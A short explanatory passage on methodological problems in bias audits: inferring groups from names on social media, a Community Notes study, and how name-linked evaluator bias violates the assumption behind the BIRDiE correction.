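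Inferring groups from names is harder in social media audits, because many users do not post under their real names. In the Community Notes study, the size of the gap also depended on how researchers inferred party. Names also pose a problem for corrections such as BIRDiE, which assumes that a name has no link to the outcome once race and place are known. An evaluator that is harsher on authors with distinctive names would violate that assumption, and this is one of the biases that audits are meant to detect.
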